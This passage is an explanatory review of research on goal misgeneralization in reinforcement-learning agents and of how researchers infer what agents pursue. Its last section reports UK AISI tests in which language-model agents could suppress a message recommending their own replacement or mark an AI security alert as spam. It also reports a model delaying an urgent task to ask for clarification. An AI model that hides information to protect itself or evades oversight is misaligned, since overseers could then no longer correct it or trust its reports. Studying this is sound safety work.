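They then repeated the training with the coin at a random position in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels. Goal misgeneralization became rarer as this share rose, and 2% was enough to cut it to about a third. At that share, an agent that ignored the coin would lose at most 2% of the best possible reward, but this small loss still changed what the agents learned. Capability failures also became more common, perhaps because chasing a coin around a level is harder than running right.

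Langosco and colleagues also tested a more formal way to separate the two kinds of failure, using artificial paths across a grid of 20 by 20 squares. They compared how probable each path was under two models. The first was a system heading for a particular square with occasional random moves, and the second was a "device" that responds in a fixed way to whatever cell lies in front of it. Paths that led efficiently to the wrong square were millions of times more probable under the first model. Paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route had only a 7% probability of coming from a goal-directed system. The method can distinguish pursuit of a wrong goal from aimless movement, but it needs a list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun, the researchers relied on where the runs ended.

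Researchers can also score the agent on the proxy goal. In another task from the 2021 paper, an agent in a maze collected keys and earned reward for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in the test. The agent went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. An agent that collected keys only to open chests would have no reason to make that mistake.

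Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt this task with at most three chests within reach. They counted the keys each agent carried, since more than three suggested over-collecting, but never used this count in training. The counts suggested that agents with low reward still had enough skill to pursue the proxy, so incompetence did not explain their scores.

### Coins collected in passing

An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate does not measure how much it has learned to seek them. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the coin invisible and measured how often the agent still collected it by accident. An agent completely indifferent to the coin would collect visible coins at that same rate. The agent collected visible coins more often, so it was not wholly indifferent to them, even though it often ran past them.

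*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) used a different control, a baseline player that chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving diagonally down and right. The paper also tested two versions of ACE, a proprietary method that Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, developed to fix the problem. ACE uses unrewarded levels with moved coins to produce two candidate goals, in effect "get the coin" and "get to the right". In the "prudent" version, the agent pursues the average of the two. In the full version, a person picks the correct goal from a pair of pictures, and the agent trains on it.

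| Player | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent | 71.70% |

The standard agent's 59% is only slightly above the 55.5% scored by a player with no interest in coins and hardly any skill. Even an agent trained to seek the coin missed it in more than a quarter of levels, so the top of the scale is below 100%. The standard agent's score is only a little over a fifth of the way from the 55.5% baseline to the ACE agent's score.

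These percentages are not comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues. Armstrong and colleagues counted the levels in which the player got the coin, so a player that died early and one that ran past the coin both count as misses. Langosco and colleagues recorded those outcomes separately and used a different baseline. Armstrong and colleagues note that the two sets of scores are quite different, and that a member of the earlier team confirmed why.

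With 50,000 test levels, the gap of 3.63 points between the standard agent and the baseline is too large to be chance, but it need not mean that the coin attracted the agent. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. If the baseline player got as far as the coin in 90% of levels and the trained agent in 96%, and both then touched it equally often by accident, the difference in survival would explain the whole gap. The invisible coin is the better control because it changes what the agent can see without changing the agent's skill.

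The difference between the agents can be clearer in single levels than in the averages. In one level, the standard agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it. In the same situation, the ACE agent turned back and collected the coin.

### The end, the wall or just right

Moving the coin showed that the agent was not mainly pursuing coins, but it did not show what the agent was pursuing. It might have learned to reach the end of the level, to touch the wall there, or just to keep moving right. These goals also coincide in ordinary levels.

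Langosco and colleagues investigated this using the agent's two outputs. An "actor" chooses the moves, and a "critic" estimates how much reward is still to come. Both use the same visual network. The critic helps train the actor but isn't used to choose moves. On 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

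The researchers then built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the actor had been seeking the states the critic valued most, it should have stopped there or come back. Instead, it went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The critic had therefore learned to value positions near the wall, while the actor had learned to move right, and neither had learned the intended goal. The actor resembles the well-trained rats that repeated their usual turn in the cross-maze.

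This result fits poorly with the researchers' own definition, under which a goal-directed model must explain the behaviour better than a mechanistic one. "Keep moving right and jump over whatever is in the way" is close to a mechanism. The agent can handle enemies and pits, but the evidence that it is aiming for a destination is weaker than the phrase "pursues the end of the level" implies.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test of intention that uses only behaviour. The test guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. If Alice waters her plants to make them grow, for example, she would have no reason to water them once they were certain to grow anyway. Outcome devaluation experiments in rats used a similar idea, but made the outcome worthless instead of certain.

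Ward and colleagues apply this test to the existing CoinRun results. The standard agent still headed for the end of the level when the coin was directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. An agent trained with coins in varied places no longer headed for the end, so by this test it did intend to get the coin. The same reasoning can be extended to the permeable wall. The agent kept going right after reaching the wall, so reaching the wall was not its reason for running right either.

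The test has limits. A coin in front of the agent is easy to get but not guaranteed, so a stricter version would award the coin at the start and see whether the agent still ran. The full definition also requires checking combinations of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues say is infeasible in practice. Behaviour can also change for an unrelated reason. In one of their examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably made the danger of the request more obvious, but a naive reading of the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

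### Does the agent register the coin at all?

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined a CoinRun agent before Koch and colleagues published the test with moved coins. It identified features in a middle layer that responded to coins, saws, enemies and walls, and estimated how each feature affected the critic's output.

Some of the network's mistakes supported these labels. In one frame, the critic's estimate of the chance of success rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching player for a saw.

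Hilton and colleagues also edited the weights to blind the agent to saws. Over 10,000 levels, deaths from saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while deaths from other causes hardly changed. This is good causal evidence that the agent uses the saw feature. Making saws completely invisible raised the figure to 32.20%, so the agent must also have had some other way of detecting them.

Hilton and colleagues did not blind the agent to coins, so the coin feature did not have the same support. When the coin moves, their network behaves like the others, running on to the end unless it bumps into the coin on the way. With the coin in random places, the same tools no longer isolate a feature that detects coins regardless of context. Several features respond to coins together with saws or coloured ground. The imaginary coin in their example was next to a wall, which may be a sign that the network had learned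 to detect a coin beside a wall, but one frame is weak evidence.

An agent for the video game Pong shows the same danger. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that importance maps for the agent highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of a player aiming past its opponent. But when the researchers hid the opponent, the agent could no longer return the ball. The opponent's height on the screen had a correlation of 0.996 with the ball's, so the agent could apparently track the ball by watching the opponent. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used similar maps to compare five agents trained on CoinRun, and linked diffuse attention to weaker performance. Such maps show where an agent's output is sensitive, but when two objects always move together, the maps are a poor guide to which one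 the agent would follow if the objects moved separately.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) reached a much stronger conclusion in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They concluded that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. They let a standard CoinRun agent ask an expert for its next move whenever it was unsure. The agent rarely asked when it met a misplaced coin, and asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin.

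To find out why, they trained two helpers to decide when to call the expert, using levels where the coin had been moved. One helper received the game screen, and the other received only the activations in the standard agent's second-to-last layer. The screen-based helper called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The activation-based helper called on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It tended to call near ledges, where coins often lay, and its decisions did not seem to depend on the coin.

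This evidence is indirect. The second helper did very well by asking near ledges, so extracting a faint signal about the coin would have done little to improve its performance. Trinh and colleagues examined only one layer and did not report training a probe to detect the coin, which would have been a more direct test.

Their conclusion also conflicts with the invisible-coin control if it applies to the same kind of agent. An agent's moves depend on the screen only through its second-to-last layer, so if seeing the coin changes its behaviour, that layer must carry some information about the coin. The two groups trained separate agents, which may differ. Taken together, the results most likely mean that such agents represent the coin weakly, perhaps only in some surroundings, and that this information has little influence on where they go.

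### Cheese or corner

The maze agent's behaviour is more mixed. Koch and colleagues trained it with the cheese always in the top right corner, and reported that it ignored cheese placed elsewhere. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a related network from the same group, trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. In new mazes, this network sometimes goes to the corner and sometimes to the cheese. Networks trained with the cheese in the top right square, or within the top right 2 × 2 squares, did not seek cheese outside the corner region. Varying the cheese's position within the 5 × 5 area may therefore have been enough to make the network sometimes seek the cheese itself.

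These mazes are better diagnostic trials than CoinRun levels. They have no loops, so each square has only one direct route to it. Mini and colleagues kept only mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split, at a square they call the decision square. An agent taking the direct route to the corner therefore cannot pick up the cheese on the way.

In about 5,200 such mazes, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Someone who always guessed "cheese" would therefore be right that often. Mini and colleagues did better with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of measurements. They used three:

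- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these three factors was larger. Together they predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, making over a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". Distance from the corner mattered most. Accuracy fell to 75.9% without it, but dropping either of the others left accuracy near 82%, because those two largely measure the same thing.

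The third measurement is the most interesting, because an efficient maze-solver would ignore straight-line distance through walls. If this distance affects the choice, the agent is drawn to cheese that is close in a straight line even when the route is long. But this finding is less secure than the other two. Mini and colleagues ran the same analysis on 13 networks trained with corner regions of different sizes. A greater straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese made the agent less likely to choose the cheese in nine networks, made no difference in three and had the opposite effect in one.

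Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the maze determines which one prevails. A single rule, such as "go up and to the right, but turn aside for cheese that looks close", also fits the statistics and could predict the same choices.

### Channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that serves as a coarse map of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 with high values wherever the cheese was.

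They tested the channels by patching in values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The cheese location encoded in these channels therefore affects the agent's choice. The 11% indicates that the channels also carry other information, since only the rest of the maze differed in that test.

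A second measurement compared them with 11 randomly chosen channels. It averaged the change in the agent's move probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese had moved. But about 70% of that effect was present when the cheese had not moved, and Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the result is somewhat weaker than they would expect from their hypothesis. The changes are small partly because the average includes many corridor squares, where there is only one sensible way to go.

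The researchers could also steer the agent by changing just one of the 32,768 numbers in that layer. When they set a number in one channel to a high value at a chosen point on the map, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for targets far from the usual route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels helped slightly. In 13 × 13 mazes, it raised the typical probability of each correct step towards the target from 0.647 to 0.695, which would about double the chance of completing a ten-step route without an error. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any of these edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

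The experiments are more direct evidence that the channels represent the cheese's location than that they represent a goal, which is how Mini and colleagues describe them. An agent that had learned to avoid cheese would also need to represent the cheese's location, and patching that information would change its moves too. Steering the agent with one number may therefore be more like giving it a false location for the cheese than giving it a new goal.

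Another of their experiments supports this reading. They recorded the layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference while the agent was running. The agent mostly ignored the cheese, often behaving just as it did when the maze had none. Adding the difference, which might have strengthened an attraction to cheese, had no effect on how often the agent went to the cheese. The subtraction also worked in other mazes, but only when the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze.

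The pull towards the corner is harder to locate. Mini and colleagues derived a similar set of changes from pairs of mazes that differed in how far the agent could go towards the top right corner. Adding these changes made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting them did not make it less likely. A follow-up project, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, found that many channels in the last convolutional layer indicate a direction to move. When the cheese is outside the corner region, these channels often point towards the corner instead. This helps locate where the wrong direction appears, but it doesn't explain how the network chooses between the cheese and the corner.

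The behavioural statistics had already revealed the two targets and the conditions that favour each. Examining the network's internals showed where some of the information about the cheese is located and how to redirect the agent, which its routes could not have shown. Neither approach explained how the network weighs the cheese against the corner in a particular maze.

Later work has made limited progress on this. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends the analysis to a game in which an agent collects up to three keys, opens the matching locks and reaches a gem. Strongly negative activations mark the places of interest and fade towards zero as the agent collects the objects, so they seem to record what remains to be done. However, the game always generates the keys in the same order, so it is a poor test of how an agent chooses between competing targets.

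*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the possibility that an agent may fail to reach its goal because it has a mistaken picture of its surroundings, even though it acts sensibly given that picture. The usual division into capability failures and wrong goals leaves this out. The study used probes to reconstruct a language model's map of a small grid world from its activations, then compared the model's moves with the best ones for that map. The redirected maze agent may be an example, since it walked competently to a place with no cheese.

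How such preferences arise is a separate question. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) approach it by predicting the choices of more than 100 maze agents from their training histories. They use hidden variables fitted to the agents' behaviour instead of their activations.

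## What hundreds of maze agents learned to prefer

A preference found in one trained agent may come from the task, the design of the network, or chance in a single training run. To tell which, researchers have to train many agents and give them all the same tests, which is practical with small mazes.

### A yellow gem or a red line

Besides running the cheese-maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in a maze. They tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so it had to choose between the old colour and the old shape. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. It seemed to prefer colour to shape, much as some image classifiers prefer texture.

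Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, and in the largest mazes the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. Some of the times the agent chose the gem, its picture may therefore have contained no line.

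The researchers built a simpler version, with mazes of 5 × 5 squares, no dead ends and objects in pure colours that were still clear at the smaller size. A training run took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents. Within each batch, the agents differed only in the random seed, a number that determines a network's starting weights and its training mazes.

To measure accidental contact, Ramanauskas and Şimşek used an invisible object, like the invisible coin in CoinRun. An agent stepped on it about 20% of the time on its way to a yellow line, so the researchers treated reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference for that object. They also counted steps to check that agents were still competent. Trained agents took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random movement.

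Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. When the researchers made the line green, many agents chose it, while others still chose the gem. The shapes were the same and neither line was yellow, so a simple preference for colour over shape could not explain the change.

The explanation lies in how the agent receives colour. A picture consists of three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either of those channels or both. Against a black background, the two channels contain the following:

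| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | line | line |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem |
| Red line | line | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line |

An agent that uses only the green channel cannot detect the red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that uses only the red channel goes to the yellow gem when the alternative is a green line. Both kinds earn full reward in training, and the random seed affects which kind develops.

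If the agents that chose the green line were using the green channel, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest, they probably still responded to shape once they could detect both objects. In that channel, a green line and a yellow gem are equally bright and differ only in shape.

The researchers tested the account on 100 new agents trained against black backgrounds. Given a choice between a red line and a green one, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent that favours the green line is probably using the green channel, so it should also favour the yellow gem over the red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), which supports the account well but leaves much unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, perhaps because it had learned about both shape and colour.

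Another result fits less well, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain it. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel could reveal it, then gave them a choice between a yellow line and a red gem. The yellow line is identical to the training goal in the red channel, so the agents should have chosen it, but about half pursued the gem. Some agents may also have learned that their goal leaves the green channel empty, which a yellow line does not.

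To look for rare behaviour, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were pure red, green or blue lines. Each test used 1,000 mazes, so these effects are too large to come from the random choice of mazes. If one training run in 512 produces a certain kind of agent, a batch of 100 runs has about an 82% chance of producing none.

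### One score for each object

Brown and Young varied what the agents learned to pursue. Each goal was an object with one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Some agents trained on one goal, and others on one and then another. There were 108 of these agents, and another 190 trained with an unrewarded distractor object in the maze, making 298 in total.

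The tests added green and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent ran 100 mazes for each pair. Brown and Young recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

They then checked whether one score per object could summarise an agent's choices, as ratings do for chess players. If objects A and B have scores a and b, the probability of choosing A over B is

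1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

A lead of 1 point means the agent chooses A 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. The formula rules out circular preferences. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C by a larger margin than either.

Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This is striking because nothing in training required an agent to have consistent preferences among objects that were never its goal. But the result doesn't show that the agent compares values, since a network that responds more strongly to some colours and shapes than to others could produce the same ranking.

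### How earlier goals affect later ones

Features differed in salience, meaning how strongly they influenced the agents' preferences. Shape generally mattered more than colour. The cross was the most salient feature, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, was the least. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The greater influence of shape need not conflict with the earlier study, because the objects, backgrounds and networks were different. Neither study supports a general rule that agents choose by colour or by shape.

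Agents also kept goals from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage rewarded neither. Its performance on red crosses would not have revealed this. The average over all two-stage agents showed the same pattern.

When the two goals shared a feature, that feature inhibited learning about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Agents that trained for equally long on two goals with nothing in common learned more about the new feature, on average. The result therefore can't be explained solely by networks losing some of their ability to learn during long training.

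These averages are more reliable than the individual examples. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show how much a different seed can change an agent's preferences.

### From conditioning in rats to a model of agents

Psychologists had already found a similar effect, called blocking, in animals. In experiments on rats, Leon Kamin paired a signal with an electric shock until the animals had fully learned the connection. In an example from *Classical Conditioning*, a light comes to predict the shock, and the experimenter then presents the light and a sound together, again followed by a shock. When the sound later occurs alone, the animal does not respond to it, even though a shock had followed it every time. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) explains that blocking ruled out the idea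 that animals learn a connection whenever two events occur close together. However, *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* notes that some researchers had difficulty reproducing the effect in rats.

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, proposed the best-known explanation. Wagner was a former student of Kenneth Spence, who had argued that rats learn gradually. According to Sharp (2024), in *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, earlier models calculated the error in each cue's prediction separately. The Rescorla-Wagner model adds up the predictions of all the cues present and calculates one error:

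ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV).

ΔV is the change in one cue's strength, λ is the maximum strength the shock can support, ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present, and α and β are learning rates for the cue and the shock. Suppose λ is 1 and the light has already reached a strength of 1. When the sound joins it, the total is still 1, so the error is zero and the sound gains no strength. If two equally noticeable cues appear together from the start, each ends at a strength of 0.5.

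The model also predicts that the light and the sound can both lose strength even though the shock still follows. If each reaches a strength of 1 in separate training, their total is 2 when they appear together, so the error is negative and both strengths fall. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* reports that Rescorla found this effect in an experiment.

Brown and Young's model, which they call latent policy gradients, uses the same idea to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. It works as follows:

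1. Ten hidden numbers, called latent variables, stand in for the agent's 4.8 million weights. A table of salience parameters converts them into a value for each of the four colours and six shapes. An object's value, v, is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape.
2. The probability that the agent reaches a lone object, instead of reaching nothing, is p = e^v / (1 + e^v).
3. The model simulates training by adjusting the latent variables in small steps. Each step increases p + τh(p) for the training goal, where h(p) measures uncertainty and is greatest at p = 0.5. The parameter τ keeps the agent from becoming perfectly reliable.
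4. If there is a second goal, the simulation continues from the values reached at the end of the first stage.
5. The final values give the probabilities of reaching either object, or neither, in each test.

The rate of increase in step 3 contains the factor 1 − τv, so learning stops when v reaches 1/τ. This limit plays the same role as λ in the Rescorla-Wagner model. Because v is the sum of two features' values, the other feature can gain less when one already has a high value.

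A simplified example reproduces the main findings. Suppose that the target is 2, all features are equally salient and all values start at zero.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

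In the second row, blue and diamond keep their values because training on the red cross never changes them. The third row shows partial blocking. Red already has a value of 1 when the second stage begins, so the red cross needs only 1 more to reach the target, and red and cross each gain half of that. The last two rows also show why order matters when two goals share a feature, an effect Brown and Young observed in the real agents.

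Salience changes each feature's share of the gain. The fitted learning rates were about 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond. If we ignore the features' effects on one another, training on a red cross gives about two thirds of the value to the cross, while training on a red diamond gives slightly more than half to red. This matches the difference between the two agents trained on those objects.

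With 57 parameters shared by all 298 agents, the model correctly predicted the direction of 87.71% of clear preferences. The figure was 79.03% when Brown and Young counted only runs that reached one of the two objects. This is probably the fairer figure to compare with the 89.73% for object scores. The scores have an advantage because they come from the same agent's other choices, whereas the model uses only the agent's training history.

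A version that ignored the first training stage scored 77.28% on the broader measure. One that treated both stages as simultaneous scored 87.10%, so the agents' past goals mattered much more than the order in which they had learned them. When Brown and Young fitted the full model only to one-stage agents, it also predicted two-stage agents better than these versions did, which is good evidence that it captures something general about how preferences form in these mazes.

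### An automatic search for revealing levels

Brown and Young could list every pair of objects in advance. In a richer environment, researchers may not know which situations would reveal a wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a training method that searches for these situations and then trains the agent on them.

The method uses regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. A mouse that always runs to the corner has little regret on average if the cheese is rarely anywhere else, so ordinary training may hardly correct it. But an adversary that picks the mazes with the highest regret will choose only those where the cheese is elsewhere. Minimax regret training aims to produce the agent with the lowest worst-case regret.

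Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent within a small margin ε of this ideal is also within ε of the best possible return on any mixture of the available levels. A mouse that ignored the cheese could not meet this standard. Choosing levels by regret also works better than choosing those with low returns, because an adversary that looked for low returns could fill training with unsolvable mazes.

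In practice, an adversary has to find the levels and estimate the regret. One method saves levels with high estimated regret and returns to them during training. A more advanced method also creates slightly changed copies of them. In the maze with cheese in the corner, ordinary training led to the wrong goal until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods worked at 1%. The most advanced one, using exact calculations of the best possible return, worked in all three test environments even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

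The best possible return on a level can rarely be calculated exactly, so the researchers also tried estimating it from the highest return the agent had ever achieved there. This failed in the game with keys and chests, where the more advanced method did worse than ordinary training. When chests are scarce, an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance, so the estimate stays too low and the regret appears small. The search can also fail if it cannot produce a level that distinguishes the goals.

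The search therefore tends to find diagnostic trials without anyone naming the proxy goal in advance. But it selects for lost reward, and an agent may lose reward on a level because it learned the wrong goal or because it cannot solve the maze. Regret alone doesn't distinguish the two.

The method also assumes that the reward is correct on these unusual levels. For the agent trained on a yellow line, someone would have to decide whether a red line or a yellow gem should count as the goal. The training reward does not settle this, because neither object appeared in training.

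### Different goals that fit the same choices

To infer a goal from choices, an observer has to assume something about how the agent turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this process the planner. It includes any biases and mistakes. Suppose an agent always goes to a yellow gem instead of a red line. Several combinations of goal and planner would produce this behaviour:

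- The agent wants yellow objects and pursues them competently.
- It wants lines but cannot detect red, so it settles for the gem.
- It wants to avoid the gem but always does the opposite of what would achieve this.
- It has no goal and follows a fixed rule that leads to the gem.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any goal can fit any behaviour if the observer allows a suitable planner. The proof is short, since one possible planner ignores the goal and always produces the observed behaviour.

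More tests can rule out some combinations. For example, changing the red line's colour could distinguish the agent that wants yellow objects from the one that wants lines but cannot detect red. But an agent that competently pursues a goal will behave identically in every test to one that perfectly fails to pursue the opposite goal. Watching an agent in more environments can therefore reduce ordinary uncertainty about its goals but may not reduce this kind.

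Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. A program that describes a goal and a planner needs only a small addition to reverse both, so the two versions are about equally simple. An explanation with no goal may be simpler still. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about what agents are likely to want or how rational they are, and that observers can't get these assumptions from behaviour alone.

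Their paper is about inferring human preferences, but the proof applies equally to maze agents. The proof does not undermine Brown and Young's predictions, because every combination that fits an agent's behaviour in all situations predicts the same choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the related point that identifying a unique reward function is often unnecessary, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome.

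The distinction matters if the planner changes. After further training that enabled it to detect red, the agent would switch to the red line if it wanted lines but still choose the gem if it wanted yellow objects. Researchers have information that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks. They know that training rewarded the agent for reaching yellow lines, which makes it very unlikely that the agent wants to avoid them and reliably fails. They can also examine the network to see whether it registers the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek inferred from choices alone which channels their agents used, so that check remains to be done.

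## Mistake, misunderstanding or different goal: tests on language model agents

A language model agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, run programs and send emails. Unlike the maze agents, it receives its task in words and may misunderstand them. An agent that doesn't pass on a message recommending its own replacement may be trying to protect itself, but it may also have misunderstood which messages to pass on, or made a mistake.

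These explanations predict different responses to a change in the situation. If clearer instructions stop the behaviour, ambiguity was a likely cause. If the agent hides the message more often when it has something to gain, it is more likely to have a goal of its own.

### Twelve factors varied at random

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea on a large scale at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The researchers built 11 simulated workplaces that each gave the model an opportunity for "unsanctioned" behaviour. In one, an assistant that selects messages for a chief executive could leave out a recommendation to discontinue the assistant. In another, a spam filter could mark a security alert about an AI system as spam. The researchers avoided the word "misaligned" because it suggests that the model has different values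 from people, which is only one possible explanation for such behaviour.

They then varied 12 factors in these scenarios:

| Strategic | Non-strategic |
|---|---|
| Whether the model has a stated goal | Instructions not to misbehave |
| Whether its goal conflicts with people's aims | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
| Whether it faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
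| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether misbehaving would achieve anything | Date of the scenario |
| Whether its written reasoning is private | Name of the tag around its reasoning |

The strategic factors change what an agent with its own goals would gain or risk by misbehaving. The researchers set each factor at random, independently of the others, in 628,653 runs with 23 models. A separate language model judged whether the unsanctioned behaviour occurred.

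They fitted a logistic regression, in which each factor multiplies the odds of misbehaviour:

odds = e^(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂).

Here b sets the starting level for a particular model and scenario, and each c is the effect of one factor's setting. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs, which is odds of 1 to 9. According to UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a stated goal and a goal conflict each multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5. Together, the two factors would multiply the odds by 2.25, giving odds of 1 to 4, or a rate of 20%.

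Odds also make it easier to compare changes from different starting levels. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by 5.2 and the second by 1.2.

### Avoiding circular analysis

The first versions of the scenarios typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers adjusted them until some did. This can create a false result. Suppose a team writes 20 versions of a scenario in which a model is threatened with replacement, runs each version 20 times, and keeps the one with the most misbehaviour. If the true rate is 5% in every version, there is a 79% chance that at least one version will show three or more cases, an apparent rate of 15% or higher. When the team removes the threat and runs that version again, the rate will probably fall back towards 5%, so the threat will seem to have tripled the rate even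 though it had no effect.

Even if luck played no part, wording tuned to one exact situation may work less well after any change. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested their adjustments on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, as well as on the combination most likely to cause misbehaviour. This makes the comparison between factors fairer, but the scenarios still aren't typical of ordinary use, because the researchers designed them to bring out misbehaviour.

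### What the factors explained

The researchers compared the two groups of factors by measuring how much each group improved the regression's fit. Suppose the strategic factors improve the fit by 60 units on their own, the non-strategic factors by 50, and all twelve factors together by 100. The strategic factors then add 60 units if they enter the regression first and 50 if they enter last. The average is 55 units, so their share of the total improvement is 55%.

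In the 17 models with enough data, this share averaged slightly over half, was mostly between 30% and 70%, and did not clearly rise or fall with capability. The split depends on which factors the researchers included, as UK AISI acknowledges, so the individual effects are more informative. The largest effects came from stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions not to misbehave, and instructions about acting independently. When a stated goal or a goal conflict clearly affected a model in a given scenario, it increased misbehaviour in 92% of cases.

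There was also some evidence that more capable models are more sensitive to goal conflict, although models varied a lot. The effect was particularly large in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, especially in a scenario where a user asks an assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. These models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the user for clarification first when there was one. Asking counted as unsanctioned because time was short, but Järviniemi and colleagues think the reason may be benign, since a tenser situation gives a model more reason to check with the user. Some of the strongest evidence for the trend may therefore reflect caution rather than a competing goal.

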